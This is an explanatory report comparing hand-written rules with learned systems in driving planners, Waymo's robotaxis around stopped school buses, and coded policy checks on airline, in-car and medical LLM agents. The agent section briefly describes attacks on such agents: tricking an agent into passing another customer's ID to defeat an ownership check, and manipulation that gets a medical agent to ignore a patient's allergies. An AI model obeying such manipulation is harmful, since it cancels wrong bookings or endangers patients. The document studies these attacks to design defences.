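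This would make the car much less obstructive on a dry road, but its safety would depend on recognising the conditions correctly. Koopman and colleagues suggest using weather and maps to anticipate danger, for example by switching to icy parameters before a bridge in near-freezing weather. If the car misses the ice and keeps a 40-metre gap, the proof for dry roads no longer applies.

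## Hand-written and learned driving planners on the same tests

The following-distance rule limits a planner but still lets it choose the route, speed and lane position. Engineers can also write the entire planner by hand. Testing hand-written and learned planners on the same scenes can show whether written driving knowledge carries over to situations the engineers didn't anticipate. The evidence about safety is indirect, because most benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort in one score.

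### How the planners work

The usual rule-based baseline is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It finds a route on the map and extracts the centre line of the lanes along it. It assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then proposes 15 paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the centre line and a metre to either side). It simulates four seconds of driving along each path, scores the results for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and chooses the highest-scoring path. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

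The speed along each path comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. People choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, and a = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and s* = 10 metres. The car accelerates at 0.74 m/s² when the gap is 40 metres, slows at 0.2 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres, and brakes at 3.2 m/s² when the gap is 5 metres. IDM is designed to produce natural driving, whereas the minimum gap in RSS is a worst-case limit.

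A typical learned planner is a neural network trained to reproduce what human drivers did next in recordings. PlanTF, for example, takes in the lanes, the nearby road users and the car's own motion, and outputs a path. Such planners are prone to drift, because a slightly wrong plan puts the car in a position that human drivers rarely got into, and the next plan tends to be worse. This problem shows up in closed-loop tests, where the car's own actions determine what it meets next, but not when each plan is simply compared with a recording.

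### An old rule against the learned planners of 2023

Dauner and colleagues compared planners in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives a detailed map and the exact position of every road user. Each scenario's score, from 0 to 100, is an average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, reduced by any penalties. The penalty for hitting a vehicle usually reduces the score to zero.

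Over 1,118 scenarios, IDM on its own scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths and 77 when they reacted. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72, and PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92. The ranking reversed when plans were scored on how closely they matched the human driver's path. IDM then scored 38, while a learned planner whose best closed-loop score was 53 scored 82.

Learned planners have since closed most of the gap. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists scores of 91.3 and 90.6 on the same scenarios for CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning. *DriveZero* (2026) reports 95.8 for a learned planner given exact object positions on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans in traffic that doesn't react. On the same benchmark, PDM-Closed scored 89.1 and the human drivers scored 94.8.

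### Advantages built into the test

Some of PDM-Closed's lead may come from nuPlan itself. In the reactive version, IDM also drives the surrounding cars. They stick to the centre lines and respond mainly to the vehicle ahead, which makes them easy for a planner built on similar rules to predict. Dauner and colleagues call this traffic unrealistically passive. They also acknowledge that the function PDM-Closed uses to score its paths closely resembles nuPlan's score. Choosing the path with the highest predicted score is therefore a good way to do well on nuPlan, but another town or evaluator might weigh comfort and progress differently.

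Look's results suggest that the resemblance between the scores explains only a small part of the lead. A hand-written planner in Look with its own cost function scored 90.0 and 90.4, within three points of PDM-Closed. That planner wasn't fully independent of the benchmark either, because it was tuned against the official score on 84 training scenarios.

A harder set of nuPlan scenarios, Test14-Hard, is biased the other way. Its designers picked scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly.

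*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the traffic problem by using a learned model of human driving to control the simulated cars that interact most with the planner's car. These cars can nudge forward, yield and cut in. The remaining cars replay their recorded paths.

| Planner | Type | Random scenarios, IDM → learned traffic | Hard scenarios, IDM → learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
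| IDM | Rule-based | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 91.3 → 90.5 | 76.1 → 67.4 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |

PDM-Closed lost a point on the random scenarios and still came first, but it lost eight points on the hard ones and fell behind both learned planners in the table. So IDM traffic had inflated the rule-based planners' scores, but mostly in difficult interactions. PDM-Hybrid's drop is weak evidence about hybrids in general, because it drives almost exactly like PDM-Closed. Its learned part changes only the path beyond two seconds, which nuPlan's controller ignores.

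The new traffic may in turn favour learned planners, since both imitate recorded human driving. The overall score also doesn't show how the planners compare on safety. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed avoided major failures, such as serious collisions, leaving the road or getting stuck, 80.9% of the time. PlanTF had a higher overall score but avoided them slightly less often (79.4%), and Diffusion Planner avoided them most often (84.2%).

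### Manoeuvres that nobody wrote

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a test called interPlan by altering nuPlan scenes. Its 80 scenarios include crashed cars, construction zones, jaywalkers and routes that require a lane change. PDM-Closed scored 42, compared with 92 on ordinary scenes, but still came first. The learned planners scored between 4 and 25.

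PDM-Closed's scores in each scenario reflect the manoeuvres programmed into it. It can shift a metre sideways, and it scored 74 at edging around parked vehicles. It has no lane-change manoeuvre, so it never reached the required lane. It scored 18 at construction zones and zero at accident sites.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing parts in a rule-based planner called RAD. RAD searches for a new route at every step instead of once at the start. It considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and rewards progress toward the destination. It also uses a library of paths taken from human driving, and when the way is blocked it reduces the penalties for leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, and 80.5 on Test14-Hard against 75.2 for PDM-Closed. The team's learned planner scored 40 on interPlan, and combining it with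 RAD raised RAD's score only from 72 to 74.

The procedure of proposing, simulating and scoring paths therefore still worked in the new scenes, but people had to add manoeuvres to the list. Because they knew where PDM-Closed had failed when they did this, RAD's results are good evidence that rules can be repaired, but weaker evidence that rules can handle situations their designers did not anticipate.

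### Roadworks in 17 cities

The roadworks test in *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real surprise. It uses 2,201 simulated scenes with cones, barrels and barricades, built from dashcam videos from 17 US cities. The main comparison uses planners developed on nuPlan, without retraining. It includes Pluto both as a plain learned planner and with a rule-based safety mechanism.

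| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Collisions | Score, reactive traffic | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | 31.3 | 39.1% |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 53.0 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto with rules (hybrid) | 57.5 | 4.7% | 59.7 | 1.6% |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points. IDM drives the reactive traffic here too, but that can't explain PDM-Closed's lead, which was about as large or larger with replayed traffic. PlanTF's low collision rate is misleading because its car made very little progress.

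None of the planners did well. Following the centre line is a useful rule on a normal road but a bad one in roadworks, which often direct traffic out of its usual lane. PDM-Closed left the permitted area in 27.3% of scenes, compared with 17.8% for the hybrid. Removing all moving traffic raised PDM-Closed's score by only 3.4 points, so the layout of the roadworks caused most of the difficulty.

The size of the gap between rule-based and learned planners is less certain than its direction. Ghosh and colleagues kept only scenes in which the human driver's path scored above 90 on nuPlan's measure, which may favor PDM-Closed because its own scoring resembles that measure. The learned planners had also trained on nuPlan's detailed maps, whereas these scenes combine OpenStreetMap with a reconstruction from a single camera, so some of their trouble may come from the unfamiliar data rather than the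 roadworks. However, retraining PlanTF on scenes from all 17 cities brought it only to about the level of Diffusion Planner, far below PDM-Closed.

### Sixteen textbook planners behind a learned camera system

All the nuPlan-based tests supply exact object positions. A real car has to rely on sensors, which can miss or misplace objects, and a hand-written planner might do badly with those errors. Look tested this with UniAD, a learned driving model from 2023. UniAD uses camera images to detect and track other cars, forecast their movements and mark the drivable road. Its learned planner then outputs six points for the car to follow over the next three seconds.

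Look replaced only UniAD's final plan, using sixteen planners that each combined one of four standard ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the motion along it. The planners received UniAD's detections, forecasts and road markings, but no detailed map, and sent six points to the same controller.

The best combination starts with hybrid A*, a search that builds a path from short arcs the car can drive and checks the car's full outline against stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts the planned steering and acceleration over three seconds. It penalises discomfort, slow progress, leaving the road and coming close to where UniAD predicts other cars will be at each moment. The optimiser tries several starting guesses, including paths shifted to either side and a braking manoeuvre, because a single guess could lead to a poor solution. It keeps the collision-free solution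 with the lowest total penalty.

The test ran in *HUGSIM* (2024), a simulator that rebuilds real drives in three dimensions and renders new camera images as the car moves. Its 436 scenarios range from scenes with no added cars to ones in which most of the added cars steer at the vehicle. A run ends at the first collision. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

score = R × average over time of [NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C)/7].

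R is the share of the route completed. The other terms rate each moment on avoiding collisions (NC), staying on the road (DAC), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). The score is multiplied by 100, so a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway through the route gets a little under 50.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Look tuned the textbook planners only on a different dataset, nuScenes, and not on HUGSIM. The second-best textbook planner, which used the same optimiser with another path search, scored 41.0, so the result doesn't depend on one combination of path search and optimiser.

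It depends on choosing the right planner. Nine of the sixteen planners beat UniAD's and seven did worse, and the average across all sixteen was 33.5. An engineer choosing by overall nuPlan score, or by closeness to human driving on nuScenes, would have picked a planner that scored 34.9 on HUGSIM instead of the one that won there. On nuPlan's ordinary scenarios, that planner scored 90.0 and the HUGSIM winner scored 81.6.

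The gains of the best planner varied a great deal with what the added car did.

| What the added car did | Gain ± standard error | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Came towards the vehicle | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossed its path | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Drove the same way | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| No added car | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
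| Steered at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. A hand-written rule works well for a standing car because the path search blocks the space the car occupies and finds a way around it. For oncoming cars, the optimiser checks its plan against their forecast positions. When a car turns towards the vehicle, UniAD's forecast is wrong, so the plan is checked against positions the car will never occupy. Whether they collide then depends mostly on timing, and UniAD's planner, which drove faster, sometimes got past before the other car arrived.

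Caution doesn't explain the textbook planner's advantage, although that planner does start more slowly. Its advantage was 14.6 points in the scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower.

Look also used the swap to test whether UniAD's crashes came from its perception or its planning. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them the textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. That inference is reasonable but not certain for each run, because once the two cars take different paths, their cameras capture different images, and the same perception system may detect an object in one run and miss it in the other. Results also vary when a run is repeated. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that a single HUGSIM episode's score had a standard deviation of 12 points, although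 this variation changed the average over 420 scenarios by less than one point. In 131 runs both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could be the cause.

HUGSIM's score doesn't account for the direction of traffic, so a planner loses no points for using the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car, even where that would be illegal or dangerous. On nuPlan, which penalises driving against traffic, planners that searched for their own path tended to lose points for cutting corners through the oncoming lane.

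### Stronger learned models

UniAD is no longer a strong baseline. In *WA-JEPA*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts the car's path together with how the scene will change. It scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, averaged over the four difficulty levels as in Look's comparison. It beat the textbook planner on easy scenarios (79.8 against 71.0) and medium ones (55.6 against 48.3), but scored lower on hard ones (30.6 against 34.8). Both scored below 14 on the extreme scenarios.

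The learned model in *DriveWLA* (2026) averages 42.3 on the same basis, about the same as the textbook planner. It takes nearly a second to compute each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 13 metres. As *VLG-Drive* points out, HUGSIM waits for each plan, so the delay doesn't lower the model's score.

Look lists two even higher scores, 48.7 for DriveZero-Scale and 54.7 for TerraTransfer++. These come from other versions of the simulator or other sets of scenarios, across which UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5. TerraTransfer++ also receives the end point of the original drive as its goal. The best learned models probably outscore the best textbook planner on HUGSIM overall. But these models differ from UniAD in perception as well as planning, and nobody has yet tested the textbook planners with a stronger model's perception.

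### Adding rules to a learned planner

Many of the strongest nuPlan systems use both approaches. A learned planner suggests a path, software adds slightly shifted copies of it to a set of candidates, and a hand-written scoring function picks one. With reactive traffic, this raised Diffusion Planner's score from 82.8 to 92.9 on ordinary scenarios and from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-Hard. Part of the gain probably comes from hand-written scoring that resembles the benchmark's own. In the roadworks test with replayed traffic, adding rules to Pluto also cut the share of scenes with a collision from 10.5% to 4.7%, a benefit that doesn't depend on how a benchmark weighs comfort or progress.

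*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds safety constraints to DiffusionDrive, a learned planner that uses cameras and lidar. During training, it penalises paths that leave the drivable area, come too close to other road users or change motion too suddenly. It also adds a component that forecasts other road users' movements. At run time, the software makes variants of the planner's top path with small changes in direction, speed and sideways position. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all these paths using the forecasts and a map, and picks the safest.

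On NAVSIM, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or goes in the wrong direction. Sural and Rajkumar call these scenes catastrophic failures. The number of catastrophic failures fell by 48%, from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 scenes (5.4% to 2.8%).

Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures to do so fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score barely moved, from 98.2 to 98.3. The map probably made the difference, because it shows where the road is but not what another driver will do. Look similarly found that explicit checks work well against stationary cars but not at all against a car whose movements the forecast gets wrong. Sural and Rajkumar don't report the effects of the training penalties and the run-time check separately, so it's unclear whether a company could get most of the benefit from the check alone.

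We don't yet know whether any of these scores predict crashes on real roads, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge for their roadworks scenes. HUGSIM adds only cars to its scenes, and nuPlan leaves out perception errors. The simulations support the narrower conclusion that hand-written driving knowledge can transfer to new places, and even to a learned perception system, if someone has written the manoeuvre the scene requires and the forecasts are roughly right. A crash rate has to come from cars on public roads, such as Waymo's robotaxis.

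## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. Its cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare their crash rate with human drivers'. They have also repeatedly broken a clear traffic law. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

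### A learned driver with a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a system built around one large learned model. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, the model can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, map the road and propose paths.

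Much of the information inside the model is stored as learned numbers that people can't easily interpret. But the model also produces structured descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which other software can check while the car drives. A separate validation layer on the car verifies the proposed paths, much like a safety filter. Waymo doesn't specify what this layer checks, whether people wrote the checks, or what happens when a path fails.

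### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street facing the right side of a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA had a single media report, but it considered earlier similar incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

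Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

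Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October while analysing a rise in violations. Between 5 and 17 November, they installed a fix on all affected vehicles that prioritises staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way. The release included other changes to driving around school buses, which Waymo didn't describe. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

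The Austin school district had documented more incidents than that, 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The district said that five incidents in November came after an earlier software update, and it asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). The November incidents alone don't show that the recall fix failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

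### Violations after the fix

An incident on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence that the problem continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching an Austin school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. The bus was loading students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

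Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. None of the vehicles crashed. When the NTSB published this preliminary account in March, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

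On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query begins that assessment, so NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed.

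The regulator's statement also doesn't mean that violations became more frequent. Waymo says the faulty behaviour began about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after it. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in those two months and 11 in the next nine months of school, the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's count rose only from 19 to 24 between late November and mid-January, so the post-fix incidents NHTSA counted probably include later ones or ones that Waymo reported itself.

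Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That would be a drop from 12 in about seven weeks the previous autumn. But citations are an incomplete measure, because the first violation that Waymo linked to the defect didn't lead to one, and the months since March include the school summer holidays.

### Stating the rule and recognising when it applies

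The school-bus rule is short, but to apply it, a car has to establish that the vehicle ahead is a school bus, that the bus's signals are active, and that the law covers the car's position on the road. If the car judged each of these correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, even a perfectly coded rule would fail to take effect at about 3% of the buses it should cover. The airline's check on flown flights is easier to apply because the booking system already records whether the passenger flew.

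A car can also recognise the situation but choose the wrong action, or follow bad advice from a person. The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others.

| Possible failure | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Missing the bus | None in the incidents described in detail, where the cars first slowed or stopped |
| Misreading its signals | Suggestive: the prompt to the remote worker on 12 January |
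| Misapplying the rule to the road layout | Unclear: the Atlanta car came from a side street, but NHTSA has published no finding on this |
| Choosing the wrong action | Strong for autumn 2025: Waymo's own account of the defect |
| Wrong human advice | Strong for 12 January: the NTSB's account |

According to Waymo's account of the autumn incidents, the cars were already yielding to the bus when the aim of not blocking priority vehicles overrode that behaviour. That aim is also sensible, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head urged companies in July 2026 to stop their cars from getting in the way of first responders. When two reasonable constraints conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority, and Waymo did so for school buses in its November fix. The conflict appeared only after Waymo changed the prediction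 method, so a test of the school-bus behaviour on the previous release could have missed it.

The case is poor evidence for either hand-written rules or learned behaviour, because Waymo hasn't disclosed which of the components involved were hand-written and which were learned. A coded ban on moving while a stop arm is out might have prevented the violations, but a hand-written rule about priority vehicles might also have caused them.

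We can't identify the cause from the validation layer either, because it could have approved these paths for different reasons. A layer that checked only for collisions would approve a path past a stationary bus if the path was collision-free. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing a bus. If the layer also checks school-bus law, it may have received wrong information about the bus's signals, or its check may have had the same conflict of priorities.

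The prompt in the January incident suggests that the car's software was uncertain, but it combined two questions, so it doesn't show whether the software had trouble with the bus or its signals. Waymo later told an Austin television station that it had worked with the school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (quoted in Koopman, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). This statement suggests that Waymo's engineers were working on how the cars recognise signals, but it doesn't establish that misread signals caused any particular violation.

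Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the car can use or reject. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the January incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His staff also ask whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. The licence explanation looks unlikely because the worker was in Michigan, and the concern is about Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection also looks unlikely because the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived, so a slightly delayed image should have shown them.

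The more basic problem is that a car that requests help because it can't interpret the signals has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A stricter design would keep the car stopped unless the remote worker said the signals were off and the car's own perception system confirmed it. This would have given the January car a second chance to avoid the mistake, but it would also cause longer waits and block more traffic, occasionally including ambulances.

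NHTSA asked Waymo about most of these points in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025. It asked how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses, whether their approach varies by location, and how the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each violation. Detailed answers could show whether the later incidents share a cause.

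### The crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers runs through June 2026 and covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts only miles driven without a human driver and compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The human benchmarks cover surface streets, not freeways. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo also reports the reduction in crashes that caused any injury. The last two columns below are calculated from the published reductions.

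| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,026 | About 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 78 |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even if the cars' true rate implied nine over this distance, the reduction would still be about 84%. However, the human benchmark is an estimate, and a different benchmark would change the size of the advantage. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The results are therefore little evidence of how the same system would do in an unmapped town.

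The crash figures also leave out dangerous violations that end without a collision, such as passing a school bus while a child is about to cross. Austin and Atlanta, where the reported violations occurred, account for only about 11% of the miles, so even if a problem specific to those cities caused crashes, it would have a limited effect on the overall rate.

Koopman objects that when people ask about school buses, Waymo cites its low rate of pedestrian injuries while choosing to keep driving near the buses. The objection is fair, because a good average doesn't justify a particular risk that the company could avoid by pausing for a few hours a day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports a more relevant claim from Waymo's chief safety officer, who expresses confidence that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are.

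That may be true, since human drivers often break this rule too. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. But comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing the share of stopped buses that each group passes illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate Waymo's share. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the rates at which human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include them.

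## Coded checks on airline, in-car and medical-record agents

Researchers can test hand-written rules more cleanly on software agents than on Waymo's cars. The facts a rule depends on are usually in a database, whereas a Waymo car has to judge from sensor readings whether a bus's signals are on. Researchers can also read the code of every check, while Waymo hasn't disclosed which of its checks people wrote by hand. In April 2026, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published three linked studies of how many safety rules engineers could write as ordinary code and how such checks affect an agent's work.

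They used three benchmarks. The airline tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). CAR-bench tests an in-car voice assistant with 58 tools for jobs such as navigation and opening windows. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gives an agent 300 tasks written by clinicians and a simulated system with the records of 100 patients.

### One call to cancel a ticket

Suppose a customer asks the airline agent to cancel a ticket but gives another passenger's ticket number. The cancel function in the original tools takes only a ticket number, so it would cancel the other passenger's ticket. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's written policy contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

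Hong and colleagues added a customer ID to the call and a line of code that compares it with the ID on record for the ticket's owner. In this example the two don't match, so the function doesn't cancel the ticket and returns an error message with the rule the call broke and the reason. The agent can then look up the customer's bookings, find the right ticket and call the function again. The IDs now match, and the function cancels the ticket.

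This ownership check is an example of API validation, one of six kinds of coded check in the study.

| Kind of check | Example for the airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Compare the customer ID with the ticket's owner |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
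| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have ordinary software, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary of the cancellation instead of one the model writes |

The agent supplies the customer ID for the ownership check, so a caller can defeat the check by tricking the agent into passing the real owner's ID. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking the customer's identity from the system's own records, so nothing the model writes counts as evidence. In principle it handles confirmations the same way, but in its airline, retail and telecom tests a separate model call stood in for the customer's confirmation screen.

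### Which agents have rules to code

Developers can only code a check for a rule that has been stated, and 68 of the 80 benchmarks (85%) that Hong and colleagues reviewed state no verifiable rules. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience.

Unstated rules can also conflict. One benchmark for phone agents requires them to ask permission each time before sharing private information, while another requires the agent to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the missing rules from the answer keys but mostly gave up. In a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse one question about whether a sales lead is qualified and answer another that is almost identical, and no single rule produces both responses.

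Only seven benchmarks clearly had verifiable rules. In two, the rules applied to single tasks. The other five had rules for the whole agent, and all of them test domain-specific agents, four in customer service.

Writing coded checks is manageable in a narrow domain because the agent has few tools. The airline agent has 16, so an engineer can consider what could go wrong with each. Developers of a general-purpose agent can't do this, so they must rely more on the model's judgement or give the agent few enough tools for each task that someone can list the rules. Hong and colleagues favour narrower agents for risk-averse companies.

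The review shows that benchmark designers haven't written rules for general-purpose agents, not that such rules are impossible. Most of the domain-specific benchmarks also lacked rules, so a narrow domain doesn't guarantee that designers will write them.

### How many rules fit in code

For the second study, Hong and colleagues went through the three written policies rule by rule. They set aside sentences that only gave information or concerned something the agent couldn't control, then asked whether any of the six kinds of check could enforce each remaining rule.

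| Benchmark | Rules considered | Enforceable in code | Share of enforceable rules that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |

Overall, code could enforce 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. Simple checks (API validation, schema constraints, confirmations and templates) were enough for 95% of those. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more engineering.

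The in-car rules show why the share can be so high. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes a competition entry for CAR-bench that moved many of its rules into the tools. One rule blocks the high beams while the fog lights are on. The software can apply it by reading the state of the fog lights. Matveev coded a rule if known facts settled the answer and left it in the prompt if applying it required interpreting what the driver meant.

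The medical figure is the least reliable because MedAgentBench had no safety policy of its own. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 more candidates, which random sampling, merging and splitting reduced to 38. The process involved no expert judgement, so the 60% is weak evidence about the rules a hospital would want.

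### Rules that code could not enforce

The remaining rules were mostly of four kinds. Some concern style, such as a rule that the medical assistant stay neutral. Others forbid making up information, such as the rule that the airline agent may give only information that came from the customer or the tools. A third kind sets out a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The fourth kind depends on common sense, such as the rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

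Engineers can sometimes change a rule so that code can enforce it. They could split the booking procedure between several agents, each handling one stage. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the relevant tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to code, but it would also block a customer who writes "I'd like compensation for the delay". A guard model could classify that sentence correctly, but it would occasionally make mistakes.

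Checks on tool calls also can't stop an agent from causing harm through what it says. Sankar and colleagues tested their checks on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate agents. Attacks that aimed to cause harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the checks and 41.0% without them. Five kinds of medical attack, including ones that get the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time when the attacker instructed the agent directly.

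*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports the same limit after translating Hong and colleagues' medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. Many of the medical tasks only retrieve information. If the agent never tries to change a record, the Cedar rules have nothing to block, whatever the agent tells the doctor.

### Violations and task success

The third study ran agents using GPT-4o or GPT-5 with and without the checks. The full written policy was in the agents' prompt in every run. In the unchecked runs, the same checks silently recorded violations but didn't block them. The medical test had two unchecked versions, one in which the agent wrote its own web requests and one in which it had eight purpose-built tools. Hong and colleagues also ran 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

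| Test | Model | Runs that broke a coded rule, unchecked | Task success, unchecked → checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical, own web requests, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% → 67% |
| Medical, eight tools, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
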